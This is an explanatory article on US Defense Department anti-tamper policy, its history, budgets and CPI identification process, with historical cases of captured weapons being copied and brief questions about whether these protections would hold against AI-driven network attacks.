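# Anti-tamper protection of US weapon systems and its limits against AI

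## What military anti-tamper protection is and who runs it

Anti-tamper is the engineering that the US Department of Defense builds into its weapons so that people who get hold of one cannot easily learn how it works. The United States sells aircraft and missiles to other governments, and its own forces lose equipment in combat, in accidents and to theft. Anyone who obtains this equipment can try to reverse engineer it, which means studying it to work out how it functions or how to copy or defeat it. Anti-tamper measures make reverse engineering slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed. They can be physical, such as an opaque coating over a computer chip, or in software, such as storing a program in scrambled form.

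### The official definitions

Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper as systems engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information (CPI). The department wants to keep adversaries from developing countermeasures to a weapon, keep the technology from reaching countries the United States did not intend to have it, and keep anyone from using knowledge gained through reverse engineering to alter a system. The definition covers both the versions US forces use and those made for export.

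The word "prevent" is optimistic. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that anti-tamper techniques "will not prevent exploitation" but serve to delay or discourage it. On that reading, a measure can succeed even if an adversary eventually breaks it, provided the break comes late enough.

A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines CPI as the parts of a US system that give its users a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine that advantage. CPI can be a software algorithm or a specific piece of hardware, in the weapon itself or in the equipment used to train on it or maintain it. A likely example is software that lets a radar pick a stealthy aircraft out of background noise. The term dates from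 1997, according to a briefing published by NDIA, a trade association of defense contractors.

CPI covers much less than everything secret about a weapon. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, from the department's school for acquisition staff (DAU), gives examples of information that does not count, such as target locations, unmodified commercial products and, more surprisingly, vulnerabilities and weaknesses. Identifying a program's CPI is a separate and difficult exercise.

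Department policy is to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" the exploitation of CPI. The directive leaves the four verbs undefined, but each has a plain example:

- **Deter.** A government that has bought twenty missiles expects to ruin several of them, and to spend years in the laboratory, before it learns anything useful. It decides not to open one.
- **Impede.** An opaque coating covers a microelectronic component, and a technician who tries to remove or dissect the component is likely to wreck it. This example is GAO's.
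- **Detect.** A sensor inside a sealed housing registers that someone has lifted the lid.
- **Respond.** On that signal the device erases the secret keys that it needs to read its own software. The software is still there, but nobody can make sense of it.

The U.S. Air Force's budget justification *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* (2019) lists technologies under development for detecting tampering and responding to it, including "advanced AT sensor hardware" and "tamper penalties".

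The same policy statement calls for cost-effective protections in proportion to the risk, and includes anti-tamper only "when warranted", so a program may conclude that it needs no anti-tamper protection. The directive also aims to let the United States sell weapons abroad without losing its investment in developing them.

### From two memoranda to a directive

The program began on February 4, 1999, when the under secretary in charge of buying weapons told the military services in a memorandum to use anti-tamper techniques in their acquisition programs. A second memorandum, in 2000, called for programs to assess their technologies routinely. A third, on January 5, 2001, made the Air Force the program's executive agent, which is the Defense Department's term for an official or service with department-wide responsibility for a task.

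For years the anti-tamper program rested only on memoranda, which carry less weight than directives. One service's anti-tamper contact told GAO, for its follow-up audit *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), that program managers might disregard the memoranda because they were so broad. GAO asked for department-wide direction. The department disagreed, saying it was already revising its rules on program protection, and in July 2008 it issued an instruction on protecting CPI. It had no directive specifically on anti-tamper until September 4, 2015, when Deputy Secretary Robert Work signed Directive 5200.47E. The directive cancelled the 1999 and 2001 memoranda and named the Secretary of the Air Force as executive agent.

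The latest change to the directive, on December 22, 2020, was administrative. It moved responsibility for the document from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, listed in the Department of Defense's 2018 version, to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The department now calls itself the Department of War, though older documents keep the former name. In August 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2015 text with the 2020 change. In September 2026 its *DoW Issuances* still showed the instruction that defines CPI with its October 2020 change. The rules in force therefore predate AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws on their own.

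### Who does what

The Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering oversees anti-tamper protection. This official directs the executive agent, sets anti-tamper policy and approves the strategy for developing new techniques. Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, used this current form of the title and described the job as that of the department's chief technology officer. The directive's main text still assigns these duties to the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, an office that the department has since split in two, so readers have to infer some of the current arrangement.

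The Secretary of the Air Force, as executive agent, has the longest list of duties. The secretary's staff write the technical guidance, train the acquisition workforce, maintain the rules on what is classified, and make sure usable techniques exist before programs need them. They compare plans across the department so that two programs with the same CPI protect it equally well, since an adversary can study the less protected copy. They confirm that a system with CPI meets its anti-tamper requirements before it goes abroad. They also assess each program's anti-tamper plan, an appendix to its protection plan that records what the program protects, how it does so, and how evaluators will check the protection. The secretary then sends written advice to the official who decides whether the program may proceed.

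The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, contributes expertise and recommends tools. It also checks that a weapon's cryptography is as strong as the level of anti-tamper protection requires. This check matters because cryptography and anti-tamper protection can fail separately, and strong encryption does little good if someone who captures the weapon can read the key off an unprotected chip.

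Each military department and defense agency runs its own anti-tamper office, which handles budgets and management. These organizations set the requirements for their weapons, design and test the protections, and arrange evaluations by people outside the program. Some also pay for research. The Navy has a separate budget line, which it uses to test immature technologies and try to make them ready for use, according to *Anti-Tamper Technology Support*, a page on HigherGov, a commercial service that tracks federal spending.

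The program manager in charge of a particular weapon does most of the practical work, although the directive's list of responsible officials doesn't include program managers. According to GAO, the manager decides whether the system contains anything critical, considers anti-tamper measures, and ultimately has to design techniques into the weapon. For most programs in 2004, this was an added requirement without separate funding, and it competed with the cost and schedule targets on which managers are judged.

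The directive assigns export controls to the under secretary for policy, but that part of the organization has moved too. In February 2026, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2026) announced that it and the department's technology security office now report to the under secretary for acquisition.

### Money and staff

The central office started very small for a department-wide program. GAO reported that in 2004 it had two full-time staff and oversaw about $8 million a year. The U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2005) lists actual spending of $8.478 million for that fiscal year. By the 2008 audit, the staff had grown to four.

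The office's budget grew substantially but unevenly after that. The U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* lists $20.4 million for fiscal 2009 under the office's budget line, program element 0605024F, and the U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2011) lists $45.8 million for fiscal 2010. HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* shows the budget falling to $25.7 million in fiscal 2014 before rising again, with $63.0 million requested for fiscal 2026.

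The official table for the fiscal 2027 budget, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), supplies the most recent numbers:

| Fiscal year | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Actual | $65.434 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $62.803 million |
| 2027 | Requested | $130.610 million |

The 2027 request is slightly more than double the previous year's amount. The table does not include a reason for the increase, and Congress does not have to approve it. The 2027 amount is less than 0.2 percent of the Air Force's $74.2 billion research and development request.

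None of these sums represents total US spending on anti-tamper. The budget line covers policy, laboratories, training, evaluations and some technology development, while the cost of protecting a given missile or aircraft is mostly in that weapon's own budget. The 2019 justification divides the $47.2 million requested for fiscal 2020 into $36.0 million for the executive agent's department-wide work, $5.1 million for the Air Force's own technology development, and $6.1 million for management, which includes civilian pay, outside advisers and travel. The management figure suggests an office of well over four people, though the document gives no headcount. Any finer breakdown is classified.

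The program also restricts access to its training and events. Horgan's *Protect your Program's Secrets*, written for the Anti-Tamper Program Office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, describes a website that gathers policy, assessments and training for acquisition staff and requires a government access card. In April 2026 the office scheduled a conference under the slogan "25 Years of Anti-Tamper Resilience". The DoD Anti-Tamper Executive Agent's *Announcing the 2026 DoD Anti-Tamper Conference* states that applicants can attend only after staff verify their security clearance and need to know. Outsiders can read the policy and the budget totals, but they cannot find out which protections a fielded weapon carries or how well those protections performed in testing.

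### Firmware, binaries, keys and signatures

Much of what anti-tamper protects is software. Programmers write software as source text, in a language people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. The binary behaves as the source text specified, but it usually lacks the names and comments that explain what each part is for. Firmware is software stored in a device to control its hardware. In a missile, for example, firmware reads the motion sensors and moves the fins. Anyone who captures the missile gets its firmware as a binary, without the source text.

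An encryption key is a secret value that a computer uses to scramble data and to recover them. The scrambling method is often public, in which case secrecy depends on the key. A missile with encrypted software has to decrypt it in order to run it, so the key must be inside the missile or reach it before use, and someone who captures the missile can search it for the key.

A digital signature lets a weapon detect changes to its software. The manufacturer computes the signature from the software and a private key, then attaches it to the software. The weapon checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. If someone alters even one character of the software, the check fails. Signing does not hide the software, so an adversary who copies a signed but unencrypted binary can still read it.

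### Holding the weapon and reaching it over a network

An opponent who has obtained a weapon can study it in private for years. If one sample breaks or erases itself, the opponent may have another. The opponent mostly wants knowledge, and coatings, lid sensors and self-erasing keys make it harder to get.

An opponent attacking over a network never touches the weapon, which is still in American service and switched on, with its keys loaded and its software decrypted so that it can run. The intruder gets in through a radio link, a maintenance computer or a software update, and may care less about how the weapon works than about making it fail or act. A coating does not stop a message that the chip underneath will accept, and the tamper sensor does not trigger because no one has opened the case, but a signature check could matter a great deal.

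The official definitions fit the first opponent. A Department of Defense instruction defines exposure as the likelihood that an adversary can obtain "the end-item" (the finished product), and threat as a foreign adversary's interest and skill in obtaining CPI. By those definitions, a missile in a guarded depot in Ohio has low exposure, however many networks its test equipment is connected to. The instruction also lists cybersecurity next to anti-tamper among the protections for CPI, but separate rules govern cybersecurity.

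The two opponents can also be the same. A laboratory that has taken apart a captured missile may find a flaw that lets it attack every other missile of that type from a distance. Anti-tamper helps by delaying that discovery. AI could help people analyze the captured binary, or it could be the intruder itself. It is unclear how far measures that the department chose to slow down a foreign laboratory would also limit a capable AI that reaches a working weapon over a network, and whether any of them could stop such an AI from changing the software that keeps the weapon from arming or firing when it should not.

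## What captured and exported weapons gave those who copied them

To decide how much protection a weapon needs, a program's planners have to estimate what a foreign laboratory would gain from it and how soon. Test results are secret, so the public evidence comes mostly from past cases in which one country took apart weapons that another had lost or sold. Popular accounts of these cases tend to make copying look easier than it was.

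On April 18, 1915, the French pilot Roland Garros came down behind German lines in an aircraft with a machine gun that fired straight ahead through the propeller. Steel wedges on the propeller deflected any bullets that hit the blades. German officers recovered the aircraft and asked the manufacturer Anthony Fokker to copy the device. His company developed something better, a synchronizing gear that timed the gun so that its bullets passed between the blades. German pilots were using the gear in combat by July.

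That is under three months, but the wreck contained no synchronizing gear to copy. Fokker later claimed to have invented his own gear in a couple of days. Historians doubt this, because Franz Schneider, a designer at another German company, had patented a similar gear in 1913, and Fokker's staff had probably started work before Garros landed. Germany learned from the capture that a forward-firing gun was worth having, but most of the engineering came from elsewhere.

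### Copying, improving and defeating

*The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999), an early guide for acquisition staff, lists three reasons to exploit someone else's weapon. The first is to transfer its technology, which usually means building a copy. The second is to improve on it by using its ideas in one's own design, as Fokker did. The third is to defeat it by building a countermeasure, such as a jammer that exploits a weakness in a missile's guidance.

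The same captured item can serve all three purposes, but their requirements differ greatly. Building a copy requires factories that can make every part, while a countermeasure may require only one fact about the item. Most of the famous cases are about copies, perhaps because outsiders can photograph them.

### The Tu-4

On July 29, 1944, an American B-29 bomber with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. The Soviet Union was America's ally against Germany but was still at peace with Japan, and it kept American aircraft that landed there to avoid provoking the Japanese. It acquired three intact B-29s this way, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. A fourth crashed nearby, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes Soviet engineers scavenging it for parts. The United States had already turned down Soviet requests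 for the B-29.

The Soviets formally launched the copying program on June 22, 1945, under the designer Andrei Tupolev. His engineers took one bomber apart, kept another intact for reference and continued to fly the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. Some 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes took part, and the secret police monitored the deadlines. The first Tu-4 flew on May 19, 1947, 23 months after the program began.

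Stalin had demanded an exact copy, on the reasoning that one change would force others. He didn't get one:

- **Skin.** Soviet mills could not roll aluminum to the B-29's standard thickness of a sixteenth of an inch. Tupolev used sheets from 0.8 to 1.8 millimeters thick, which meant checking the strength of each part again. The finished aircraft was still only about one percent heavier than the original.
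- **Engines and guns.** The Tu-4 had Soviet engines, and cannon in place of the American machine guns.
- **Tires.** Soviet industry could not make tires of that size, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

The engineers reproduced the analog computer system that let gunners aim and fire remote turrets, although Western observers had thought they couldn't.

The Soviets also already knew a great deal. Their factories had built American Wright engines under license for years, so a substitute engine was available. Tupolev was already designing his own long-range bomber. The captured aircraft came with manuals, and a Soviet air regiment was flying dozens of other American bombers.

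Accounts differ on how literal the copying was. In CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, the museum curator Von Hardesty describes engineers taking the B-29 apart "almost rivet by rivet". Leonid Kerber, who worked on the project, preferred to call the Tu-4 an "analog". He admitted that the team copied some pointless details, including a repair patch on the fuselage, but said they did so to protect themselves from the police. CBS News also reports that the Soviets copied some of the B-29's flaws. Both bombers had engine fires, but the Soviet engine wasn't a copy of the B-29's, so the fires are weak evidence of blind copying.

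The Tu-4 became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, four or five years after the B-29 first saw combat, when jets were already making the Tu-4 obsolete. It could have reached New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. It still gave the Soviet Union a bomber that could carry an atomic bomb, and one dropped a test weapon in October 1951. Air & Space Forces Magazine considers the effect on Soviet industry more important than the aircraft itself, because hundreds of suppliers had to learn modern materials, electronics and production methods. By that account, the copying program's most lasting benefit was the ability to design better aircraft later.

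### The K-13 missile

The AIM-9 Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that homes in on its target's heat. Taiwanese pilots first fired it in combat on September 24, 1958, against Chinese fighters. Four days later, a Sidewinder lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. After some persuasion, China passed a captured missile to the Soviet Union.

The Soviet copy, the K-13, which NATO called the AA-2 Atoll, entered limited service in 1960. An improved version, the first to enter widespread production, followed in 1962. The copy was close enough to the original that when NATO countries later obtained some, their engineers could swap parts between the two missiles and both still worked. But the heat-seeking head on the 1962 version needed about 22 seconds to settle before firing, a long time in a dogfight, compared with 11 for the original.

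Soviet engineers already had a radar-guided air-to-air missile, the K-5, so they knew about rocket motors, fuzes and launching from a fighter. They still learned a lot from the Sidewinder. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of the team that built the K-13, compared it to "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". He said it also changed how his colleagues approached later missiles.

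Accounts differ on the source of the Soviet copy. In his book on the Sidewinder, Ron Westrum credits plans supplied by Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow. Wennerström did leak information about the missile, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the missile from China. If the engineers also had drawings, two years is too short an estimate of how long a laboratory with only the missile would need to copy it.

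The Soviet Union supplied the technology back to China in 1962 as part of a fighter deal. By 1967, nine years after the dud failed to kill a Chinese pilot, China had finished testing its own version of the missile, the PL-2, and was producing it.

### The J-11B fighter

China based its J-11B fighter on the Su-27, which it bought from Russia. The first Su-27s arrived in 1992, and in the mid-1990s China bought a license to assemble up to 200 more at Shenyang as the J-11. These came as kits with Russian engines and radar. China stopped taking the kits around 2004, after roughly a hundred. By then Shenyang was flying the J-11B, a version of the same airframe with Chinese radar, electronics and weapons, which entered service in about 2007.

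Shenyang learned more than it would have from a wreck, because its workers had assembled the airframe many times with Russian tools, documents and help. But they lacked the engine. China had been developing its own, the WS-10, since the 1980s, but it was unreliable when it first went into the J-11B, and China kept buying Russian engines for years. A laboratory can measure a turbine blade to a thousandth of a millimeter and identify the alloy, but it can't determine from the blade how the factory cast it or how many others the factory rejected.

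Russian officials and manufacturers accused China of copying the Su-27 in breach of the license. Chinese industry representatives answered that their aircraft looked the same outside but was different inside. Both were partly right, since the airframe is a copy but the electronics improve on those of the export model, from which Russia had deliberately withheld its best equipment.

### LUCAS and the Shahed

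In the most recent case, the United States copied an Iranian weapon, the Shahed-136, a cheap propeller drone that flies to a programmed location and explodes. The Arizona company SpektreWorks makes the US version, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). An unnamed US official quoted in TWZ's *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran* said that the military "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it. The US military announced its first unit armed with LUCAS in December 2025 and first used the drone in combat on February 28, 2026, in strikes on Iran.

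Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, later confirmed the origin on the record. "We captured it, pulled the guts out," he said (EurAsian Times, 2026). Neither he nor the earlier official gave a date or place in the published remarks, so outsiders cannot work out how long the copying took.

LUCAS may resemble the Shahed only superficially. SpektreWorks lists a range of 444 miles and a payload of 40 pounds for the FLM 136, a practice target closely related to LUCAS, while the Shahed flies about 1,242 miles with an 88-pound warhead. It is unclear whether LUCAS performs like the practice target. The US also added features that let the drones coordinate with one another, and some carry Starlink satellite terminals, according to TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026).

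The Shahed contained few technical secrets. Its shape follows earlier Israeli and German concepts, and its engine is a clone of a German one. The United States already knew how to build far more advanced weapons, and it mainly took from Iran the idea of a long-range weapon cheap enough to use in large numbers. LUCAS, the US copy, costs about $35,000. The first announced use for such copies was as targets for practicing how to shoot them down, and the US military had shown no public interest in other uses before December 2025.

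Russia acquired the same drone with Iran's permission, so it didn't have to reverse-engineer it. *From Shahed to Geran* (CSIS, 2026), a study from a Washington think tank, describes a $1.75 billion deal about two months after the drone's first documented use in Ukraine in September 2022. In 2023, Russian factories introduced their own versions, called Geran. One of them soon had a different navigation unit, flight controller, warhead and engine. The new engine was a Chinese copy of the same German design. One drone had a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin.

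### Recent losses and what is known about them

LUCAS is now itself a weapon that opponents can recover. The evidence varies in quality:

- **Confirmed.** In September 2026, a fishing boat off Florida hauled in a drone of the Shahed type, and Eglin Air Force Base admitted that it had lost one. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman*, describe it as apparently from the same family as the drones used against Iran.
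- **Plausible.** In March 2026, a social media account posted that people in Iraq had found an almost intact LUCAS. The military news site Sandboxx reproduced the post.
- **Claimed.** Iran's army announced in October 2026 that it had shot down a LUCAS over Bandar Abbas, and Iranian state media published a photograph of wreckage and mentioned an earlier shootdown in July. The United States had not confirmed the loss when DeCamp (2026), in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, reported the claim.

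None of these reports establishes that anyone has exploited a LUCAS. Recovering a weapon does not necessarily mean learning something from it, and governments have reasons to exaggerate or hide both. In 2011, for example, Iran captured a largely intact American RQ-170 stealth drone. It later displayed drones of the same shape, one of which Israel shot down in 2018, so it evidently copied the outline. Iran also claimed to have extracted the drone's data, but outsiders have not been able to verify that.

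The war in Ukraine has produced much more wreckage and a clearer record of adaptation. The first Shahed that Ukrainian forces recovered, near Kupiansk on September 13, 2022, had a satellite receiver, with motion sensors as a backup. Ukraine jams or fakes the satellite signals so that the drones drift off course. Russia responded with antennas that use several receiving elements to cancel interference from different directions. In early 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that electronic warfare could still neutralize nearly half of the drones in some night attacks. CSIS does not, however, trace particular jamming methods to particular wrecks.

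### Why a countermeasure needs less than a copy

To jam a Geran, Ukraine needs to know which signals the drone relies on and how its antenna rejects false ones. It does not need to understand the engine, airframe or warhead, or be able to build the drone.

During the Second World War, Germany developed both a countermeasure and a copy from the same wreck, and the countermeasure took much less time. In February 1943, days after British bombers first used a new ground-mapping radar called H2S, one of them crashed near Rotterdam and the Germans recovered the set. It worked at a wavelength of about ten centimeters, much shorter than German radars used. Knowing this, German engineers could build Naxos, a receiver that warned of such radars, and submarines were carrying it by that autumn. Building a radar of the same kind was harder because it required a special transmitting tube and the rest of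 the equipment around it. The German night-fighter version reached service only in the last weeks of the war, about two years after the crash.

Huber and Scott open their guide with an invented example in which a US drone crashes on enemy territory with an undamaged missile on board. The missile works well against enemy jamming only because of special algorithms in its software. If the enemy can read the software out of the processor, it can update its jammers to defeat the missile, and the US loses its advantage in the air within days. The enemy doesn't need to be able to build the missile to do this. When a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane landed in China in 2001, the worry was also more about what China would learn than about whether it would build a copy.

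A countermeasure also reaches further than a copy, since a jammer that defeats one missile can work against all the others of its type.

### How long it took

| Case | How the copier got it | Start | Result | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker's synchronizing gear | Aircraft came down behind German lines | April 1915 | In combat, July 1915 | Under 3 months |
| Naxos warning receiver | Crashed bomber | February 1943 | On submarines, autumn 1943 | About 8 months |
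| German ten-centimeter radar | Same bomber | February 1943 | In night fighters, spring 1945 | About 2 years |
| Tu-4 | Emergency landings | July 1944 | First flight, May 1947; fully operational, 1948–49 | Nearly 3 years; 4 to 5 years |
| K-13 | Unexploded missile, via China | September 1958 | Limited service, 1960; improved version, 1962 | About 2 years; about 4 years |
| J-11B | Purchase, then license | 1992 | In service, about 2007 | About 15 years |
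| Geran | License from Iran | Late 2022 | Russian versions, 2023 | About a year or less |
| LUCAS | Captured Shahed | Not public | In combat, February 2026 | Unknown |

The copying times depend heavily on the starting date chosen. The usual claim that the Soviets copied the B-29 in two years counts from the order of June 1945 and leaves out the previous eleven months, when they already had one. Counting from the license would shorten the J-11B's total by several years. The J-11B took longest even though China had the most help, partly because Shenyang first spent years assembling the licensed version.

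The sample is also biased toward success. Successful copies end up in museums and magazines, while a laboratory that spent five years on a captured seeker and learned nothing has no reason to announce it. A planner who averaged the cases in this table would therefore overestimate what a captured weapon usually yields.

### What changes when the advantage is in software

Tupolev's engineers could see and measure almost everything they needed, and they spent most of their effort manufacturing the parts. With software, the difficulty is in getting the program out of the chip and understanding it. Anyone who can read a missile's program can duplicate it perfectly in seconds. The old cases contain almost no information about how hard it is to extract and understand a protected program, because neither the B-29 nor the Sidewinders that were copied had encrypted software.

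The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long copying encrypted software would take, which could be longer or shorter. A laboratory facing well-encrypted software might make no progress before the weapon is retired. Whereas the Tu-4 program advanced part by part over two years, a laboratory that found the key could have the complete software the same afternoon, though it would still need time to work out what the software does.

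The owner of a captured or exported weapon may also not notice that an enemy has learned from it. Western governments discovered the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, at a Moscow air show in August 1947. Observers assumed the three bombers that flew over were the missing B-29s, until a passenger version appeared, which the Soviets could not have captured. If an enemy changes the software of a jammer, there is nothing similar to see, and the owner might first learn of the change when its missiles start to miss.

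Older lessons still apply to the physical parts. Reading a jet engine's control software would not have solved China's problems with casting and reliability. But manufacturing knowledge is increasingly stored in files, which thieves can take from a contractor without touching a weapon. Production is also moving closer to the front. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports a $9 million contract for Machina to prove that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote locations. An opponent who captured such a site intact might find the manufacturing instructions along with the drone, whereas Tupolev needed a thousand draftsmen to draw up instructions for his copy.

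## Deciding what needs protection and how much

An adversary that captures a missile gets thousands of parts, but most would teach it nothing new. Protecting all of them would cost far too much. One office that GAO interviewed for its 2004 audit expected to need $87 million to protect two technologies. A program therefore has to identify the few parts worth protecting before it designs the protection.

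### From a parts list to an approved CPI list

According to DAU, the program's engineers first compare US and foreign technology to find areas where the United States is well ahead. They also read the guides that list which facts about the weapon are classified, check the conditions on any export licenses, and search a database of the CPI that other programs have identified. They use this information to set thresholds. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) defines a threshold as a boundary beyond what is available commercially or already in adversaries' inventories. If an adversary already has radar chips as powerful as the American ones, the American chips give no advantage worth protecting.

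The engineers then break the weapon down to the lowest level they can and look for anything above a threshold. Early in a program, before hardware exists, they compare performance requirements with that threshold, and they move on to actual components as the design matures. They need this much detail because a protective coating has to go on a particular chip inside the radar, not on the radar as a whole.

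The program manager approves the resulting list, which goes into the program protection plan and its anti-tamper appendix. The official who decides whether the program may proceed then approves the list as part of those documents. The program also enters its CPI in the shared database, where later programs can find it.

A program office that finds no critical program information (CPI) must record that finding in writing. A military official told GAO for its 2004 audit that program offices didn't need their service's anti-tamper contact to agree with that conclusion. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) now requires program offices that think they need no protection to coordinate with the service's anti-tamper office.

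Under the guidebook, programs should review the list before each major decision and whenever they update hardware or software. They should also drop technologies that no longer give an advantage, but the process for this is less developed. In *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022), the Pentagon's director of anti-tamper noted that a working group still had to develop criteria for removing the CPI label.

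The department calls CPI organic if a program develops the technology itself and inherited if the program takes it from another weapon or project. A program that inherits CPI can't just copy the old rating, because the same chip may be much easier to capture in the new system. The program has to work out the new system's exposure, reconsider the consequences of losing the technology, and add protection if the existing measures are too weak.

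### Consequence, exposure and threat

Once a program has its list, it rates the risk to each item using three factors.

The consequence of compromise is the damage to US military advantage if an adversary gets the CPI, plus the time and resources the United States would need to regain that advantage. An algorithm that engineers could replace in a month would rate lower on this factor than a chip that took ten years to develop, if losing either would do the same initial damage.

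Exposure, or how likely an adversary is to obtain the physical item, depends mostly on where and how forces use the weapon. DAU tells programs to assume by default that the weapon will be exported, which is the highest level of exposure. This can waste money if the weapon is never exported, but waiting for export approval can mean a long delay. The office with the $87 million estimate planned to add protection only if the government approved the weapon for export, and it thought applying the techniques properly might take five years.

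Programs rely on intelligence agencies to assess the threat, meaning foreign adversaries' interest and skill, country by country. According to the Department of Defense instruction on CPI, the assessment covers five factors, including a country's technical competence, its interest and its ability to absorb what it obtains. If AI helped a less capable country understand captured software, that country's ratings for competence and absorption should rise.

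It is less clear how the three factors combine. A checklist from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space programs, describes a calculation that uses only two of them. Engineers determine the exposure of each piece of CPI in the fielded system and the consequence of losing it. Together these set an anti-tamper protection level, which determines whether the item needs anti-tamper measures. If it does, the program has to design them.

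This calculation omits threat, although DAU counts it as part of overall risk. This is probably because different protections address different factors. DAU describes anti-tamper as a way to counter exposure, while measures such as personnel security counter the threat. The checklist cites guidance from 2013 and earlier, so the department may also have changed the formula since.

Outsiders can't calculate a rating for a real weapon. The detailed scales for consequence and exposure are in the department's *AT Guidelines*, which acquisition staff have to request. The database of other programs' CPI is on a secret network, and even people with access to that network need a specific reason to see the database. The public documents also leave out how many protection levels there are and what each one requires.

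### An invented example

Suppose a program is developing a new air-to-air missile. Its seeker, the device in the nose that finds and follows the target, has an algorithm for telling aircraft from decoys, a commercial processor that runs the algorithm, and a custom radar chip that the program took from a Navy ship.

A survey gives some idea of how specialists would classify these parts. Donatelli, an engineer at the missile maker Raytheon, asked 26 government and industry experts to judge 29 candidate items by "gut feel" (*Critical Program Information (CPI) Test Vector*, 2013). Three of the items closely resemble the parts of the invented seeker.

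| Part of the invented seeker | CPI? | Reason | Votes on a similar item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking algorithm | Yes, organic | Unique, and an enemy who understood it could design better decoys | 25 yes, 1 no |
| Commercial processor | No | Anyone can buy one | 0 yes, 25 no |
| Custom radar chip | Yes, inherited | Performs above the threshold | 25 yes, 0 no |

The threshold makes a big difference. When Donatelli asked about a custom radar component below it, 5 voted in favor and 21 against.

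The radar chip needs a new rating because an enemy rarely captures a warship, but a missile can land in enemy territory without exploding, as the Sidewinder did in 1958. The processor isn't CPI, but the engineers may need to protect it anyway because it holds and runs the algorithm.

Suppose the United States decides to sell the missile. If the program followed the default, it already rated exposure as if the missile were for export, so the sale changes little. But if it justified a lower rating because only US forces would have the missile, the planned sale triggers a reassessment. Exposure goes up while the consequence of losing the algorithm stays the same, so the algorithm and the radar chip may both need higher protection levels.

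The processor remains off the list because exporting an ordinary part doesn't make it valuable, even though it makes the part easier to obtain. The experts voted 25 to 2 that a US export would not make an algorithm CPI if it didn't otherwise qualify.

The program could also sell a less capable missile with a simpler algorithm, much as Russia withheld its best electronics from the Su-27s it sold to China. If the simpler algorithm gave no technical advantage, most of the experts would not call it CPI (the vote on a similar item was 19 to 7), so the program would have less to protect.

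### How the list goes wrong

Real weapons have many more parts than this, and some program managers have produced lists that were much too long or too short. GAO's 2004 audit described a manager who reported 400 critical technologies, the term then in use. An intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager listed an entire system as one critical technology, and the agency recommended splitting it into about 15.

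Some managers instead underestimated what needed protection. Two reported that their systems had no critical technologies, but a committee that reviews exports of stealth technology told them to reconsider. Another thought a weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified, although the policy also covers unclassified technology.

A program with a list of 400 items can't afford to protect them all and has no good way to choose among them, even if the list includes everything important. GAO blamed much of the confusion on the definition of a critical technology, which covered any technology whose compromise would reduce combat effectiveness, shorten the weapon's useful life in combat or significantly change the program's direction. A cautious manager could argue that almost any part met this definition. Many of the officials GAO interviewed didn't know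 they could get help from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

GAO did not name the program with 400 technologies or explain why the agency rejected about 350 of them. The case is good evidence that two groups of officials can disagree by a factor of eight, but it doesn't establish that 50 was the right number.

Donatelli tried to measure the problem by comparing the official definition with the experts' majority view, which he treated as correct. The definition in force at the time identified only 8 of the 16 items that the experts considered CPI, and wrongly included 3 of the other 13. With the department's more detailed guidance added, it identified 10 but wrongly included 6. A definition proposed by NDIA, the contractors' association that hosted his talk, did best, identifying 14 and wrongly including 3. Donatelli counted every ambiguous case as "not CPI", so vague definitions scored worse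 at finding CPI than they might have if a careful team had applied them.

The department adopted its current, narrower definition in 2015. In 2022, Woods reported NDIA's complaint that identification was still "often not accurate, consistent, or repeatable", so two programs may treat the same technology differently. Other parts of the department were still using older definitions. Woods also presented the industry view that "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter", because money spent protecting old technology cannot go to new weapons. Woods gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much the 2015 definition helped.

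### What the definitions leave out

Even a program that follows the procedure perfectly will leave some dangerous weaknesses off its list.

Suppose the engineers add a radio link to the invented missile so that a pilot can redirect it in flight. The program should reassess its CPI because the design has changed. The link gives an intruder a new way in, but it doesn't raise the missile's exposure. The Department of Defense guidebook tells programs to consider known vulnerabilities when they choose protections, but it describes the purpose of those protections as stopping "hands-on, reverse engineering attacks" on the CPI. Woods wrote in 2022 that the department was updating its anti-tamper directive to make this focus on hands-on threats clearer, so it was not planning to extend anti-tamper to network attacks.

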